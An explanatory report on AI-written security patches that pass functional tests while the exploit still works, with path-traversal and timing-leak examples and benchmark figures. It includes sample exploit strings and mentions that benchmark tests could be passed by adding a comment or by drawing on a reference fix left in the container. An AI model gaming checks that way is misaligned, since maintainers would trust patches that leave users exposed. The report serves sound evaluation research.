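# Security patches that pass functional tests but leave the vulnerability exploitable

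## What does it mean for a patch to pass its tests and stay exploitable?

A security patch is a change to a program meant to remove a vulnerability, a flaw that lets an attacker make the program leak data, crash or run the attacker's commands. Language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, now write such patches. The usual evidence for accepting a patch is that the project's own tests still pass. Those tests mostly check that the program does its ordinary job, so a patch can pass them all while the attack it should have stopped still succeeds.

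This matters beyond research in 2026 because widely used open-source projects are merging many AI-assisted security fixes. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) announced an initiative in which engineers from the security firm Trail of Bits use OpenAI's models to find vulnerabilities and write patches for projects such as cURL, Go and Python. The engineers check every finding by hand, and the maintainers, who run each project, decide which patches to merge. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* counted 37 merged changes after the first week, some of which only added tests or features. By early November, Trail of Bits' *From the maintainers* reported 679 patches written and 472 merged. These totals do not separate patches drafted by a model from those written by an engineer.

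### Vulnerabilities, exploits and tests

A web application might keep its customers' documents in the folder `/srv/uploads` and use a function that adds a file name to the folder's path and returns the file. Given `report.pdf`, the function returns the report. It is vulnerable because it never checks that the resulting path is still inside the folder. Two dots mean "the folder above", so an attacker can enter `../../etc/passwd` and get the server's list of user accounts.

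The string with the dots is an exploit. *SoK* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of automated vulnerability repair, defines an exploit as an input that compromises a security property. Here the property is that the server sends out only files in the uploads folder. Security researchers call an input or script that demonstrates the flaw a proof-of-concept exploit, or PoC. Some papers call it a "proof of vulnerability" (PoV).

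Real vulnerabilities are often harder to see. In October 2026 the developers of PHP, a programming language that runs many websites, released fixes for two flaws that had been in the code for decades, CVE-2026-109618 and CVE-2026-109619. In one of them, according to Help Net Security's *PHP2Shell* (2026), data from one web request could survive after PHP had freed the memory that held it, and a later request could then use the stale data. A CVE is the public identifier of one vulnerability, while a CWE identifies a type of weakness that can occur in any program. The download function, for example, suffers from CWE-22, path traversal, and CWE-835 covers loops that never end.

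Any check on a program needs an oracle, a way to decide whether the program's behaviour is correct. A project's functional test suite consists of its existing tests, which check that given inputs produce the expected behaviour. For example, a test of a download function might request `report.pdf` and use a byte-for-byte comparison with the stored file as its oracle. A security test fails while a given vulnerability can be triggered and passes once it cannot. For the same function, it would send `../../etc/passwd` and pass only if the function refuses the request. Developers often add a test with their own fix. This maintainers' fix test, which papers call a PoC+ test or a developer's test, may later be used to judge other people's patches.

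Memory errors require another kind of oracle, because a C program that reads one byte past the end of a buffer (a fixed-size block of memory) may keep running and print the right answer. A sanitizer is instrumentation that stops the program and reports the error when it occurs. It would not help with the download function, since reading the account list involves no memory error.

### From the report to the merged patch

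Hu and colleagues divide automated repair into analyzing the vulnerability, generating a patch and validating it. Validation usually consists of several checks, and each misses faults that another would catch.

Patching starts with a vulnerability report. In Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026), a group at Georgia Tech gave each coding agent a code repository with its build tools, an input that crashed the program (a proof of concept, or PoC) and the log of the crash. A coding agent is a language model that can read and edit files and run commands. Anyone who receives such a report can reject it if the input does not reproduce the crash, but reproducing the crash does not show how many other inputs reach the same flaw. This handicap is peculiar to security work. Li, Shezan and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a second survey with the same short title, observe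 that tools for ordinary bugs typically start from a test suite, while vulnerability repair starts from a single PoC.

The model then writes a candidate patch, which nobody has validated yet. Meta (2025) describes how to repair crashes found by fuzzing, which means feeding a program many generated inputs until one breaks it. The repairer reads the stack trace (the chain of function calls that led to the crash), finds the root cause, changes the code and verifies the change. Finding the cause can be hard because, as Li and colleagues note, a program often crashes at a different point from the one that needs repair. Writing a patch doesn't screen out bad ones, but a team can add a filter at this stage. According to the newsletter AppSec Santa (2026), one agent in the Chrome browser's pipeline proposes patches, a second picks one and others write tests for it before a developer reviews the result.

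The next step is the build, which turns the source code into a program that runs. The build fails if the patch has a syntax error or, in many languages, calls a function that does not exist. A successful build does not show that the program is safe, since a patch that only added a comment to the download function would also build.

The functional tests reject patches that break something the developers thought to test. If a patch makes the download function refuse any name that contains a dot, the request for `report.pdf` fails and the suite catches the mistake. If the patch instead refuses only names that begin with a slash, every test passes, because ordinary tests seldom include hostile input, but a request for `../../etc/passwd` still returns the account list. Many projects automatically build and test each proposed change, a practice called continuous integration, and a patch that passes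 these checks looks finished.

Exploit replay would reject the slash patch. This step runs the PoC against the patched program, with a sanitizer if the flaw concerns memory, to see whether the attack still works. However, it needs a PoC, and Hu and colleagues qualify their description of it with "if available". It also tests only the input it is given. For example, a patch might go through the file name once and delete every `../` it finds. The PoC would then fail, but an attacker who sends `....//....//etc/passwd` would still get the account list, because each deletion leaves a new `../` behind. Only a held-out exploit, one for the same vulnerability that was not available while the patch was being written, would expose the mistake. Replay alone would also accept a patch that removed the download feature altogether, so functional tests that cover the feature are needed too.

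Some teams add static analysis, which examines the code without running it. The last step is review by a person, usually a maintainer in open-source projects. A reviewer can reject a patch for reasons that tests don't cover, for instance because the new check is in the wrong function and the next developer will bypass it. But review has no fixed standard and depends on how much time the reviewer has and how well they know the code. After its first week on Patch the Planet, Trail of Bits judged that finding bugs had become the easy part of the work, compared with confirming findings, writing patches that maintainers will accept and hardening the surrounding code.

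### Four outcomes

Functional tests and exploit replay measure different things, so a patch that builds can have any of four combinations of results. The examples are all patches to the download function.

| | Exploit blocked | Exploit still works |
|---|---|---|
| **Functional tests pass** | The hole is closed and the program works. *The function works out the full path and refuses anything outside the uploads folder.* | The program works and the hole is open. *The function refuses only names that begin with a slash.* |
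| **Functional tests fail** | The hole is closed and the program is broken. *The function refuses every name that contains a dot.* | The hole is open and the program is broken. *The function returns only the first 1,000 bytes of any file.* |

This report is about the patches in the upper right-hand cell, which pass the functional tests but leave the vulnerability exploitable. Patches in the lower row fail a test, which gives someone a reason to look again. *Why LLMs Fail* (Al-Maamari, 2026) sorted a model's patches for Java vulnerabilities into these four classes, plus a fifth for patches that did not compile. It calls the working but insecure patches, 33 of 319, the greatest risk in deployment because they would go through continuous integration unnoticed. The upper left-hand cell is the desired outcome, and the share of outputs in it is the functional-and-secure rate. Papers report this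 rate under names such as secure-pass@k and func-sec@k, where k is the number of attempts a model gets per task.

A patch's position depends on which tests and exploits its evaluators have. The patch that deletes `../` stays in the upper left as long as the original PoC is the only known exploit. It moves to the right when somebody tries the longer string, even though its code hasn't changed.

The table also has no cell for a patch that merely differs from the maintainers' own. Suppose the maintainers' version of the download function answers a forbidden request with "not found", and their fix test requires that answer. A model's patch that answers "forbidden" would fail the test, and a script that scores patches by that test would record a failed repair. But the patch has closed the hole, and it has broken nothing unless another part of the application relies on the exact reply.

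### Plausible patches and root-cause fixes

Researchers call a patch plausible when it passes every check they apply to it, whether or not it is correct, so the term's meaning depends on the checks. Al-Maamari gives the traditional sense, from work on ordinary bugs, in which a plausible patch passes all the tests. For Hu and colleagues, a plausible patch has passed security validation but may still not fix the vulnerability, because the validation may not have been thorough. A patch called plausible in one paper may therefore never have been tested against an exploit, even if another paper uses the term for patches that have passed such a test. Counts of plausible patches from different papers are comparable only if the papers used the same checks.

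A root-cause fix corrects the faulty logic behind a vulnerability, not just the place where the failure appears. For example, a program might read an image's width from the file without checking it. Three function calls later, a copying routine uses that width, writes past the end of a buffer and crashes. A check inside the copying routine prevents that crash but leaves every other routine that relies on the width exposed. Checking the width when the program first reads it would protect them all. A fix at the point of the crash can be enough if only one route leads to the flaw, but a single PoC cannot establish whether that is the case.

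Li and colleagues require an effective security fix to close the given vulnerability, introduce no new bugs or vulnerabilities, and preserve what the program did before. A finite set of tests can show that a patch fails any of these conditions, but it can rarely prove that the patch meets all three.

People were writing incomplete fixes long before language models did. Li and colleagues cite earlier research in which about 7% of security patches failed to close their vulnerability fully. In a recent case, PHP's maintainers led the work on the October fixes for two flaws, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Urges Immediate Patching of Critical PHP Flaws*. Four weeks later, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reported that a new release had to repair an incomplete fix for the same two flaws. An incomplete patch is therefore not evidence that a model wrote it, and a failure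 rate for models is little help in comparing them with people unless someone has put human patches through the same checks.

### Repairing a known hole and writing a new one

Newly written code can also pass its tests and be vulnerable. A developer might ask a model to write the download function from scratch, get the version without the path check, see the test with `report.pdf` pass, and deploy the function. As with a patch, the developer has taken passing tests as evidence of safety, even though the tests included no input that an attacker would send.

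Repairs and new code call for different evaluations. In a repair, the vulnerability is known, and if there is a PoC, the evaluator has at least one input that must no longer trigger it. Any vulnerability in new code is still undiscovered, with no CVE or exploit to replay, so the evaluator has to anticipate what an attacker might try and write security tests for it. A coding agent working on an existing project can fail in both ways in a single change, leaving an old vulnerability open and adding a new one.

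Failed repairs and insecure new code also have different consequences. Insecure new code creates a new exposure, whereas a failed repair leaves an existing one in place while users believe they are safe. Li and colleagues note that CVEs usually become public after the vendor has released a patch. If that patch is incomplete, attackers learn where to find a flaw that is still exploitable, just as defenders stop checking for it.

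## Why do functional tests say so little about whether a vulnerability is fixed?

A project's functional tests usually passed on the vulnerable version, because developers would probably have noticed a failure before release. The tests may be good at catching other mistakes, but passing them again after a patch is little evidence that the vulnerability is fixed.

### The empty patch

The vulnerable download function takes a few lines of Python:

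```python
import os

BASE = "/srv/uploads"

def serve(name):
    path = os.path.join(BASE, name)
    with open(path, "rb") as f:
        return f.read()
```

Its functional suite might contain three tests, where `REPORT` and `MINUTES` hold the bytes that the two files should contain:

```python
def test_file():
    assert serve("report.pdf") == REPORT

def test_subfolder():
    assert serve("2026/minutes.txt") == MINUTES

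def test_missing_file():
    with pytest.raises(FileNotFoundError):
        serve("nothing.txt")
```

All three tests pass, although the function still has its path traversal flaw. A patch that changes nothing therefore gets a perfect functional score, so that score is not evidence that the vulnerability was fixed.

Some benchmarks for vulnerability repair include only vulnerabilities that functional tests miss. For *Vul4Py*, Bui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 100 vulnerabilities from 60 Python projects. In each case, the project's own non-security tests had to pass on both the vulnerable and the fixed version, while a security test taken from the developers' fix had to fail on the vulnerable version and pass on the fixed one. An empty patch would therefore pass the functional tests in all 100 cases without passing the security test in any. Because the cases were selected this way,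 the result does not estimate how often test suites miss vulnerabilities in general. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026) applied the same condition to 226 CVEs, using functional and security tests that a coding agent wrote from scratch, and 215 met it. *Detect Repair Verify for Securing LLM Generated Code* (2026) starts with newly generated programs that pass every functional test but fail a fixed set of security tests.

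A report of an ordinary bug usually includes a failing test, or enough information to write one. If a customer complains that a shop charges the wrong total for a discounted order, a developer can write a test using the order and the right total. The test fails before the repair and passes afterwards, which is evidence that the repair worked. For a vulnerability, by contrast, the existing suite has no test that fails before a good patch and passes after it.

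Of the tests that evaluators run on a patch, only the project's existing suite was written before the vulnerability was discovered. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) also uses tests that maintainers committed with their fixes, to check whether a patch behaves as the developers intended on inputs close to the bug. A person or model repairing a new vulnerability would not have these tests.

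### When passing lowers confidence

A patch that passes the functional suite can even be slightly less likely to fix the vulnerability than an untested one. Suppose a team has 100 candidate patches, of which 30 fix the vulnerability. Suppose also that 90% of the fixes pass the suite, with the rest failing because they change behaviour that a test asserts, and that 95% of the other patches pass. On average, 27 fixes and 66.5 other patches pass, so about 29% of the passing patches are fixes, compared with 30% of all 100 candidates.

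Bayes' rule gives the general relationship:

odds of a fix after a pass = odds before × (pass rate of fixes ÷ pass rate of non-fixes)

Passing a test raises confidence in a patch only if fixes pass more often than other patches. In the example, the ratio of their pass rates is 0.90 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.95, so a pass slightly lowers the odds that a patch is a fix. If 90% of the fixes but only 10% of the other patches passed a security test, 27 of the 34 passing patches, or 79%, would be fixes.

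Patches that leave the vulnerability in place can pass more often than real fixes, because a fix has to change what the program does for some inputs, and an old test may depend on the old behaviour. For example, a test of the download function might request `2026/../report.pdf` because an old web page links to the report that way. A patch that refuses every name containing two dots or starting with a slash would fix the vulnerability but fail this test, while an empty patch would pass it. Developers' tests may also not reach the patched code or not check the behaviour it affects, as *DeepDiff* (2026) points out. If no test does either, good and bad patches pass equally often, so passing doesn't change the odds that a patch is good.

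*DeepDiff* addresses that weakness by running the vulnerable and patched programs on inputs that do not trigger the flaw. The old program's behaviour serves as the expected result, so nobody has to write assertions. This can reveal damage that the project's own tests miss, but an empty patch would again get a perfect score because it behaves exactly like the old program, so the patched program also needs to be tested against an exploit.

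Measured pass rates can be much more favourable than the invented ones. In Al-Maamari's study of Java patches, 277 patches compiled. Of the 80 that stopped the exploit, 79 passed the full test suite, as did 33 of the 197 that did not stop it. So 71% of the patches that passed stopped the exploit, compared with 29% of all those that compiled. The suite was informative here because most of the patches that did not stop the exploit also failed at least one test.

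But part of that advantage may come from how the test suites were assembled. Al-Maamari used Vul4J, a dataset of Java vulnerabilities. Iannone, Bui and Scandariato (2025) report in *A Match Made in Heaven?* that its suites date from just after the fix, so they can include the developers' tests for the vulnerability itself. A suite from before the fix would not have had those tests. Al-Maamari does not say whether the functional score excluded the vulnerability tests. If it included them, some patches may have counted as breaking the program only because they left the vulnerability open. The median functional score was 99.9% of the human fix's, which fits this explanation but does not prove it.

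### Chosen inputs and every possible input

A functional test checks that the program produces the expected result for one chosen input. The security requirement for the download function is that no name an attacker sends may make it return a file from outside the uploads folder. A single name that does so shows that the function is still vulnerable, but passing tests cannot show that it meets the requirement unless they cover every possible input, because an attacker can send one that the developers did not test.

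Adding random inputs helps little if very few of them trigger the flaw. Suppose a C program reads a 32-bit length from a file, adds one and allocates a buffer of that size. For the largest possible length, 4,294,967,295, the sum wraps round to zero and the program writes into a buffer with no room. If 10,000 tests each use a random length, the chance that at least one uses this value is about 10,000 ÷ 2³², or 2.3 in a million. It would take about three billion tests to have an even chance. An attacker who has read the code can trigger the overflow with a single file containing that length. Developers do not choose test values at random, and one who had thought of this overflow would try the largest length first, but that test would already be written with the attack in mind.

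Some flaws appear only some of the time, even with the right input. In a race condition, the result depends on which of two operations happens first, so an exploit may fail once and succeed on the next attempt. Le and colleagues therefore ran each PoC ten times and rejected a patch if any run produced a crash related to the vulnerability.

Two patches to the download function show how much depends on the choice of input. One is the patch that deletes every `../` in a single pass, which takes one extra line at the start:

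```python
    name = name.replace("../", "")
```

The other works out the full path, follows any symbolic links (entries that point to another file) and refuses anything outside the folder:

```python
def serve(name):
    base = os.path.realpath(BASE)
    path = os.path.realpath(os.path.join(base, name))
    if not path.startswith(base + os.sep):
        raise PermissionError(name)
    with open(path, "rb") as f:
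        return f.read()
```

Without the separator `os.sep`, the check would also accept files in a neighbouring folder such as `/srv/uploads_old`. *P2PATCH* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2026) describes a fix to the Java library plexus-utils that left this gap open for more than nine years.

The table gives the results of six tests on the two patches and the unchanged function. The first three are the functional tests. The other three pass if the function does not return the account list.

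| Requested name | Empty patch | Deletes `../` once | Checks the full path |
|---|---|---|---|
| `report.pdf` | pass | pass | pass |
| `2026/minutes.txt` | pass | pass | pass |
| `nothing.txt` | pass | pass | pass |
| `../../etc/passwd` | **fail** | pass | pass |
| `....//....//etc/passwd` | pass | **fail** | pass |
| `/etc/passwd` | **fail** | **fail** | pass |

All three versions get the same score on the functional tests. The reported exploit, `../../etc/passwd`, works against the empty patch but not the deletion patch. The longer string works against the deletion patch, which shortens it into an attack, but is harmless to the unpatched function because the server has no folder called `....`. Testing the old version therefore could not have revealed this exploit, and an evaluator who tested only the longer string would have accepted the empty patch.

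The last attack works against both because `os.path.join` discards the first part of a path when the second part starts with a slash. Iranmanesh and colleagues likewise warn that a patch that rejects one relative path may still accept an absolute one.

*When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports a real patch that parsed correctly and passed the available tests, all of which used benign inputs. A manual review then found that the original injection path, a route by which input can become part of a command or query, was still there. The paper calls such a patch a silent failure.

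*Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (Wang, Basque and colleagues, 2026) uses terms from programming language theory to describe replaying the PoC, the test suite and generated variants of the PoC as a "complete but not sound" check. A program that passes a sound check will never show the forbidden behaviour. Replay cannot guarantee this, since the flaw may be reachable by a path that none of the inputs takes. A complete check never rejects a good program, but functional suites are not always complete, since they can reject a correct fix if it changes behaviour that an old test asserts.

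### Violations that leave the output correct

Sometimes a test triggers the flaw and still passes. Al-Maamari calls security failures silent because the program can return correct output while remaining exploitable. How an evaluator can detect the violation depends on where its effects appear.

A sanitizer can catch memory errors that leave the output correct. But Iranmanesh and colleagues note that sanitizer reports and crashes are evidence only of failures those tools can detect, and that injection, path traversal and authorization flaws often cause no crash.

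A functional test can miss leaked data even when the data is visible in the output. For instance, if a profile page returns a user's password hash along with the name, a test that checks only the name still passes. To catch the leak, developers would have to specify what the response must leave out or compare the whole response with an exact expected value.

Timing leaks are harder to test for, because a single output may contain no evidence at all. This function checks a secret token, such as the key that a program sends to prove its identity:

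```python
def valid(guess, token):
    if len(guess) != len(token):
        return False
    for a, b in zip(guess, token):
        if a != b:
            return False
    return True
```

A token check that stops at the first wrong byte still gives the right answer for every guess, so it passes every functional test of its output. But it takes slightly longer to reject a guess whose first byte is correct. An attacker who can measure the difference tries all 256 values for the first byte, keeps the slowest and moves on to the second. For a 16-byte token, this takes at most 4,096 different guesses, each repeated enough times to average out the timing noise. Guessing the whole token at once could take up to 2¹²⁸ guesses.

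*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) explains why a single run cannot settle some security questions. It represents a run as a trace, the sequence of states a program goes through, and a program as the set T of all its possible traces. A trace property P is a set of acceptable traces. A program satisfies P if T ⊆ P, meaning that all its traces are acceptable. Access control is a trace property because it requires every operation to be within the requester's rights, so a single run in which the download function returns the account list is enough to prove a violation.

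Other policies concern the relationship between runs. Noninterference, for example, requires that the commands of users with high clearance have no effect on what users with low clearance see. Whether a trace is acceptable then depends on whether the program could also produce that trace with the high-clearance commands removed. Clarkson and Schneider call a policy on a program's whole set of traces, T, a hyperproperty. A hyperproperty H is a set of sets of traces, and a program satisfies it if T ∈ H.

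One of their examples uses the policy that a program's possible outputs must not depend on a secret bit. Suppose one program can output 0, 1 or the secret each time, while another always outputs the secret. Only the first satisfies the policy, because its possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever the secret is. But if the secret is 1, both programs can produce a run that outputs 1, and an evaluator who sees only that run can't tell which program produced it.

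Every information-flow policy that Clarkson and Schneider examined is a hyperproperty. They do not claim that all such policies must be, because researchers have no generally accepted definition of an information-flow policy.

Whether a program is secure also depends on what the attacker can observe. *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties* (2014) discusses observational determinism, a policy under which runs that look identical to a low-clearance user at the start must continue to look identical. The paper gives a program that satisfies this policy but may still be unacceptable if attackers can measure execution time. Similarly, a policy that covers only the token check's answers would miss its timing leak.

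Testing can still find many of these violations if it compares runs. *Verifying Hyperliveness* (2020) describes self-composition, which checks noninterference by combining copies of a program, each with its own variables. A tester can similarly run the program twice with the same public input but different secrets, then compare everything an outsider could observe. A difference between one pair of runs is enough to show a violation, at least in a deterministic program. An ordinary functional test doesn't compare runs, because it only checks the output for one input against an expected output.

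For some policies, even testing pairs of traces is not enough. Generalized noninterference extends noninterference to programs that can behave differently on the same input. Clarkson and Schneider's version requires that, for any two traces, there is a third with the secret inputs of the first and the public events of the second. A tester who has not seen the third trace cannot conclude that the program cannot produce it.

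### Security tests in project suites

The limits of functional tests would matter less if project suites also contained many security tests, but these appear to be rare. Iannone and colleagues offer some evidence of this, although their aim was to collect examples of such tests. They built VuTeCo, a tool that uses language models to find security-related tests and match them to known vulnerabilities. They ran it on 427 open-source Java projects with a history of vulnerabilities, having excluded 388 others that had no tests the tool could process. Of the 1,105,491 tests in these projects, VuTeCo flagged 319 as security-related, and two researchers confirmed 224, or about one in 4,900.

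The true number is probably higher. On a labelled test set, the model found only 10 of 21 security tests. If it missed the same proportion in the 427 projects, they would contain about 470 such tests, or one in 2,400. It may have missed more, because its training data included only six tests for cross-site scripting and two for authentication. On the other hand, Iannone and colleagues used the latest version of each project in May 2025, so the count includes any tests that developers added with a fix or later. Those tests would not have been available to someone writing the original patch.

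A large project may need thousands of tests for its ordinary functions and only a few for each known vulnerability, so a low share of security tests doesn't necessarily mean that a suite is poor. The share of vulnerabilities with a test is more relevant. VuTeCo correctly matched tests to 29 of 1,238 known vulnerabilities. This too is a lower bound, because the matching model found only 9 of 21 correct pairs when it was evaluated.

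Developers sometimes fix a vulnerability without adding a test for it. Iannone and colleagues note that none of the three commits that fixed CVE-2010-0684 in ActiveMQ, a messaging system, added a test. Even when a fix commit does include a test, that test may check something other than the vulnerability. When Iannone and colleagues assumed that every test added or changed in a fix commit tested the vulnerability, they found 12 of the 21 genuine pairs of vulnerabilities and tests, but also 29 false ones. Bui and colleagues therefore checked such tests by hand and discarded those that accompanied unrelated changes or only confirmed that a new feature worked.

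### Would better suites be enough?

The objection that all this counts against poor test suites, not against testing, is largely right about the missing tests. Iannone and colleagues reproduce one for a path traversal flaw in Apache JSPWiki, a program for running wikis. It is an ordinary unit test that sends a crafted address and checks that the program forwards the request to the wiki's main page. The test fails on the vulnerable version and passes on the fixed one. Likewise, the three hostile names in the table are enough to distinguish the three versions of the download function. A suite with tests like these provides much stronger evidence that a vulnerability is fixed than one without them.

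Even a test labeled "security test" may not attack anything. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* took its CVEs from a collection called CVE-Factory and had to replace the tests that came with them. Many of those tests searched the patched source code for a keyword or an error message, so a patch could pass by adding a comment and leaving the vulnerability in place. The replacement tests must reach the program from outside, as an attacker would. The functional tests must use the same entry point, so a patch that disables it also loses points for functionality. A test suite that cannot run counts as failed, so a broken test setup is not counted as a successful repair.

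Even well-designed security tests cover only the attacks their writers thought of. Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation*, examined this in newly generated Python code. Each task had visible tests, which could guide the model, and hidden tests, which they ran only on the final program. They separated the two by type of behaviour or attack, so a hidden test might keep the same security requirement but change the encoding, the nesting or a boundary value. Some programs passed all the visible tests but failed hidden ones under every way of using the tests that they compared across the benchmarks.

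Test feedback cannot correct a program that passes the visible tests but is still vulnerable, because the model has no failed test to respond to. In one part of the study, two models made five attempts at each of 11 tasks. A visible test failed in only 21 of the 110 cases, and feedback led to four repairs.

The full-path version of the download function has the same limitation. It passes all six tests, and its check works if attackers control only the name they request. If they can also write to the uploads folder, they can request an ordinary file and replace it with a symbolic link to `/etc/passwd` after the check but before the function opens it. A seventh test could cover this attack, but only if whoever wrote it had thought of this race condition. Even then, the test would expose the flaw only when the replacement happened in the brief interval between the check and the opening of the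 file.

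## How often do language models' vulnerability repairs leave the exploit working?

In each of six evaluations from 2025 and 2026, the best system failed to stop the exploit in between 16% and about 75% of all repair attempts, including attempts that produced no usable patch. A second rate, the share of patches passing the functional tests that still leave the exploit working, measures the risk a maintainer takes by merging a patch because the tests pass. Most studies don't publish enough data to calculate this rate. It was 29% in Al-Maamari's study of Java repairs, which is unusual in publishing the underlying counts.

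Early results already depended on which vulnerabilities researchers chose. *Examining Zero-Shot Vulnerability Repair with Large Language Models* (Pearce, Tan and colleagues, circulated in 2021 and published in 2023) tested models that were shown no example repairs. According to *PATCHEVAL* (Wei, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), those models repaired nearly all the synthetic vulnerabilities, which researchers create for testing, but did much worse on real ones. The later evaluations discussed here all use real vulnerabilities.

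### Java repairs from a single prompt

Al-Maamari tested a Gemini Flash model on 64 vulnerabilities from Vul4J. The model received the vulnerable code and the name of the weakness, with instructions to fix it and preserve the code's other behavior. It couldn't run the program or see test results. It wrote five patches per vulnerability, and one of the 320 was excluded because of a timeout. Al-Maamari calls the model Gemini 2.0 Flash in the paper's introduction and Gemini 3.0 Flash later, so it is unclear which one produced the results.

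Of the 319 remaining patches, 112 passed all the functional tests, but 33 of those left the exploit working. The other 79 (24.8% of all 319) also stopped the exploit. Another 164 (51.4%) failed both the exploit test and the functional tests, 42 did not compile, and one stopped the exploit but broke a functional test.

The mean functionality score was 0.832, even though only about a third of the patches passed every functional test, because the score gives partial credit. It divides the number of tests a patched program passes by the number the human fix passes. A patch that breaks one test in a thousand therefore scores 0.999 but still counts as a functional failure.

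The published averages show that most of these failures were small. The averages are consistent only if patches that did not compile scored zero, so the 277 that compiled must have averaged about 0.96. Nine of the 164 patches that failed both checks also scored zero, which leaves an average of about 0.98 for the other 155. A typical patch in the largest failure group therefore left the vulnerability exploitable but failed only around 2% of the functional tests.

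Some or all of those failures may have been in the maintainers' fix tests, which the Vul4J suites can include. In the extreme case where all 155 patches failed only those tests, they would have passed the suite that existed before the fix, and 188 of 267 passing patches (70%) would have been exploitable. The true rate cannot be calculated from the published figures, but it may well be higher than 29%.

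The mean security score was much lower, at 0.251. A patch gets 1 if it stops the exploit and 0 if it does not, with a deduction for warnings from Semgrep, a static analysis tool. Since 80 of the 319 patches stopped the exploit, and 80 ÷ 319 is 0.251, the deduction evidently had no effect. Al-Maamari combines the two scores into a Security Repair Score:

Security Repair Score = C × (0.5 × security score + 0.5 × functionality score)

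C is 1 if the patch compiles and 0 otherwise. The mean score was 0.542, only slightly above the score of about 0.5 that an empty patch would get. The median was 0.499.

Scores clustered around 0.5 and 1, with only one patch between 0.8 and 1. Al-Maamari concludes that security repair is an "all-or-nothing" capability and that refining a failed patch is unlikely to help. But the formula would produce these clusters anyway, because the exploit test has only two outcomes and counts for half the total. A patch that closes nine of ten attack routes gets the same security score as an empty patch if the test's exploit uses the tenth.

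Results also varied by type of weakness. The model fixed 45% of the infinite loops but none of the input validation flaws, although 95% of its patches for those flaws compiled. Permission flaws produced the most patches that passed the functional tests but stayed exploitable, with seven out of 20, while only three fixed the flaw. One likely reason is that functional tests usually act as an authorized user, so a missing permission check doesn't change their results. These 20 patches cover only four vulnerabilities, so the result may not apply to permission flaws generally.

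### Missed flaws and failed patches

A model can also leave an exploit working because it fails to detect the vulnerability. In *VulnRepairEval*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had models find the vulnerability themselves, giving each one the vulnerable source file without naming the flaw or pointing to the faulty lines. The model could return a patch or answer that none was needed.

The benchmark contains 23 Python CVEs from 2017 to 2024. Wang and colleagues started with 448 CVEs and used a language model to search about 2,500 linked web pages for exploit code that would run. They judge a patch by running the exploit in two isolated containers that differ only in whether the patch is installed. The patch passes only if the exploit succeeds in the unpatched container and fails in the patched one.

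Gemini 2.5 Pro did best of the 12 models, stopping 5 of the 23 exploits (21.7%). Four models stopped none. DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash had similar overall success rates (13% and 9%) but mostly failed in different ways. DeepSeek V3 returned no patch for 20 of the vulnerabilities, but all three patches it did write stopped the exploit. Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote 18 patches that could be applied to the code, and 16 of them left the exploit working.

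DeepSeek V3's perfect record is less impressive because all three flaws were of the same simple kind. Each program loaded YAML data with a function that could run commands hidden in the data. Wang and colleagues note that fixing one of the flaws required only switching to a safer function.

Wang and colleagues also ran the models in a coding agent called SWE-agent. With it, DeepSeek V3 missed far fewer vulnerabilities and stopped six exploits, the most in the study. The related model DeepSeek R1 stopped only one, down from four without the agent. They attribute the overall gains mainly to better detection rather than better repair.

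No functional tests were run on these patches, so nobody knows how many of Gemini 2.0 Flash's 16 failed patches would have passed the project's own test suite. Bui and colleagues point out that *CVE-Bench*, by Wang, Liu and Xiao, also reports no functional criterion for its 509 CVEs.

### PatchEval

Wei and colleagues ran both kinds of test on a larger collection, PatchEval, which has 1,000 CVEs from Go, JavaScript and Python projects. Of these, 230 come with an environment for running the program. For 192 of the 230, the researchers got a public exploit test working, usually one that developers had committed with their fix or soon after. They wrote the tests for the other 38 themselves.

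In the standard setting, a model had one attempt and received the vulnerable function, a description of the CVE and an earlier repair of a similar weakness. Gemini 2.5 Pro again did best among ten models. Its patches stopped 58 exploits, and 52 of those patches also passed the functional tests. The same model in SWE-agent stopped 61 exploits and passed both checks on 53, or 23.0%.

For each of the ten models without an agent, between 172 and 189 of the 230 patches failed the exploit test. Some of these patches did not compile. Wei and colleagues do not report how many passed the functional tests, so it is unclear how many a project that relied on its test suite would have accepted.

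The systems succeeded 32.5% of the time on average when the human fix changed one to five lines, compared with 7.7% when it changed more than 20 lines. None repaired any of the seven vulnerabilities whose fix involved more than two files.

### From 23% to 84%

In July 2026 the project released *PatchEval-Verified*, a revised set of tests for the same 230 CVEs. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, using the model GPT-5.6 Sol, passed the tests for 193 CVEs (83.9%). Even the lowest-scoring of the nine listed systems, OpenCode with Qwen3.7 Plus, passed for 144 (62.6%).

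The revision loosened exploit tests that had accepted only the maintainers' way of fixing the vulnerability, but it also strengthened tests that had let bad patches pass. According to the project's README, the original CVE fix may fail some of the new tests. At least some of the new tests therefore appear harder, so easier tests alone don't explain the rise.

How much of the rise comes from the tests and how much from the models is impossible to calculate from the published results. That would require running old models on the new tests or new models on the old ones, and no model appears in both sets of results. Other conditions changed too:

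- **Systems.** Ten of the 13 original entries were models answering a prompt. All nine new ones are coding agents.
- **Location of the flaw.** The original 23% came from an agent that knew the vulnerable function. The new agents receive the CVE description and the repository, and have to find the function themselves.
- **Functional tests.** The original headline figure required a patch to pass the available functional tests. The revised benchmark decides success with a single script, and its README describes only checks for the vulnerability. If the script runs no functional tests, the fair comparison for 83.9% is the 26.5% of exploits that SWE-agent stopped.
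- **Access to the fix.** Each container image includes a patch file based on the original fix. The README tells users not to use reference information as a source of repairs, but does not say whether the software removes this file before an agent starts work.

Better models probably account for much of the increase, since the new agents did far better without being told where the flaw was. But a later evaluation gives reason to doubt that they account for all of it. In *ExploreRepair*, Tran, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) used 169 of PatchEval's vulnerabilities, after excluding those that lacked either kind of test and seven whose tests did not compile. They told the agents which function to repair but withheld the CVE description, the type of weakness and the exploit test. They also removed the reference patches from the containers and disabled network access.

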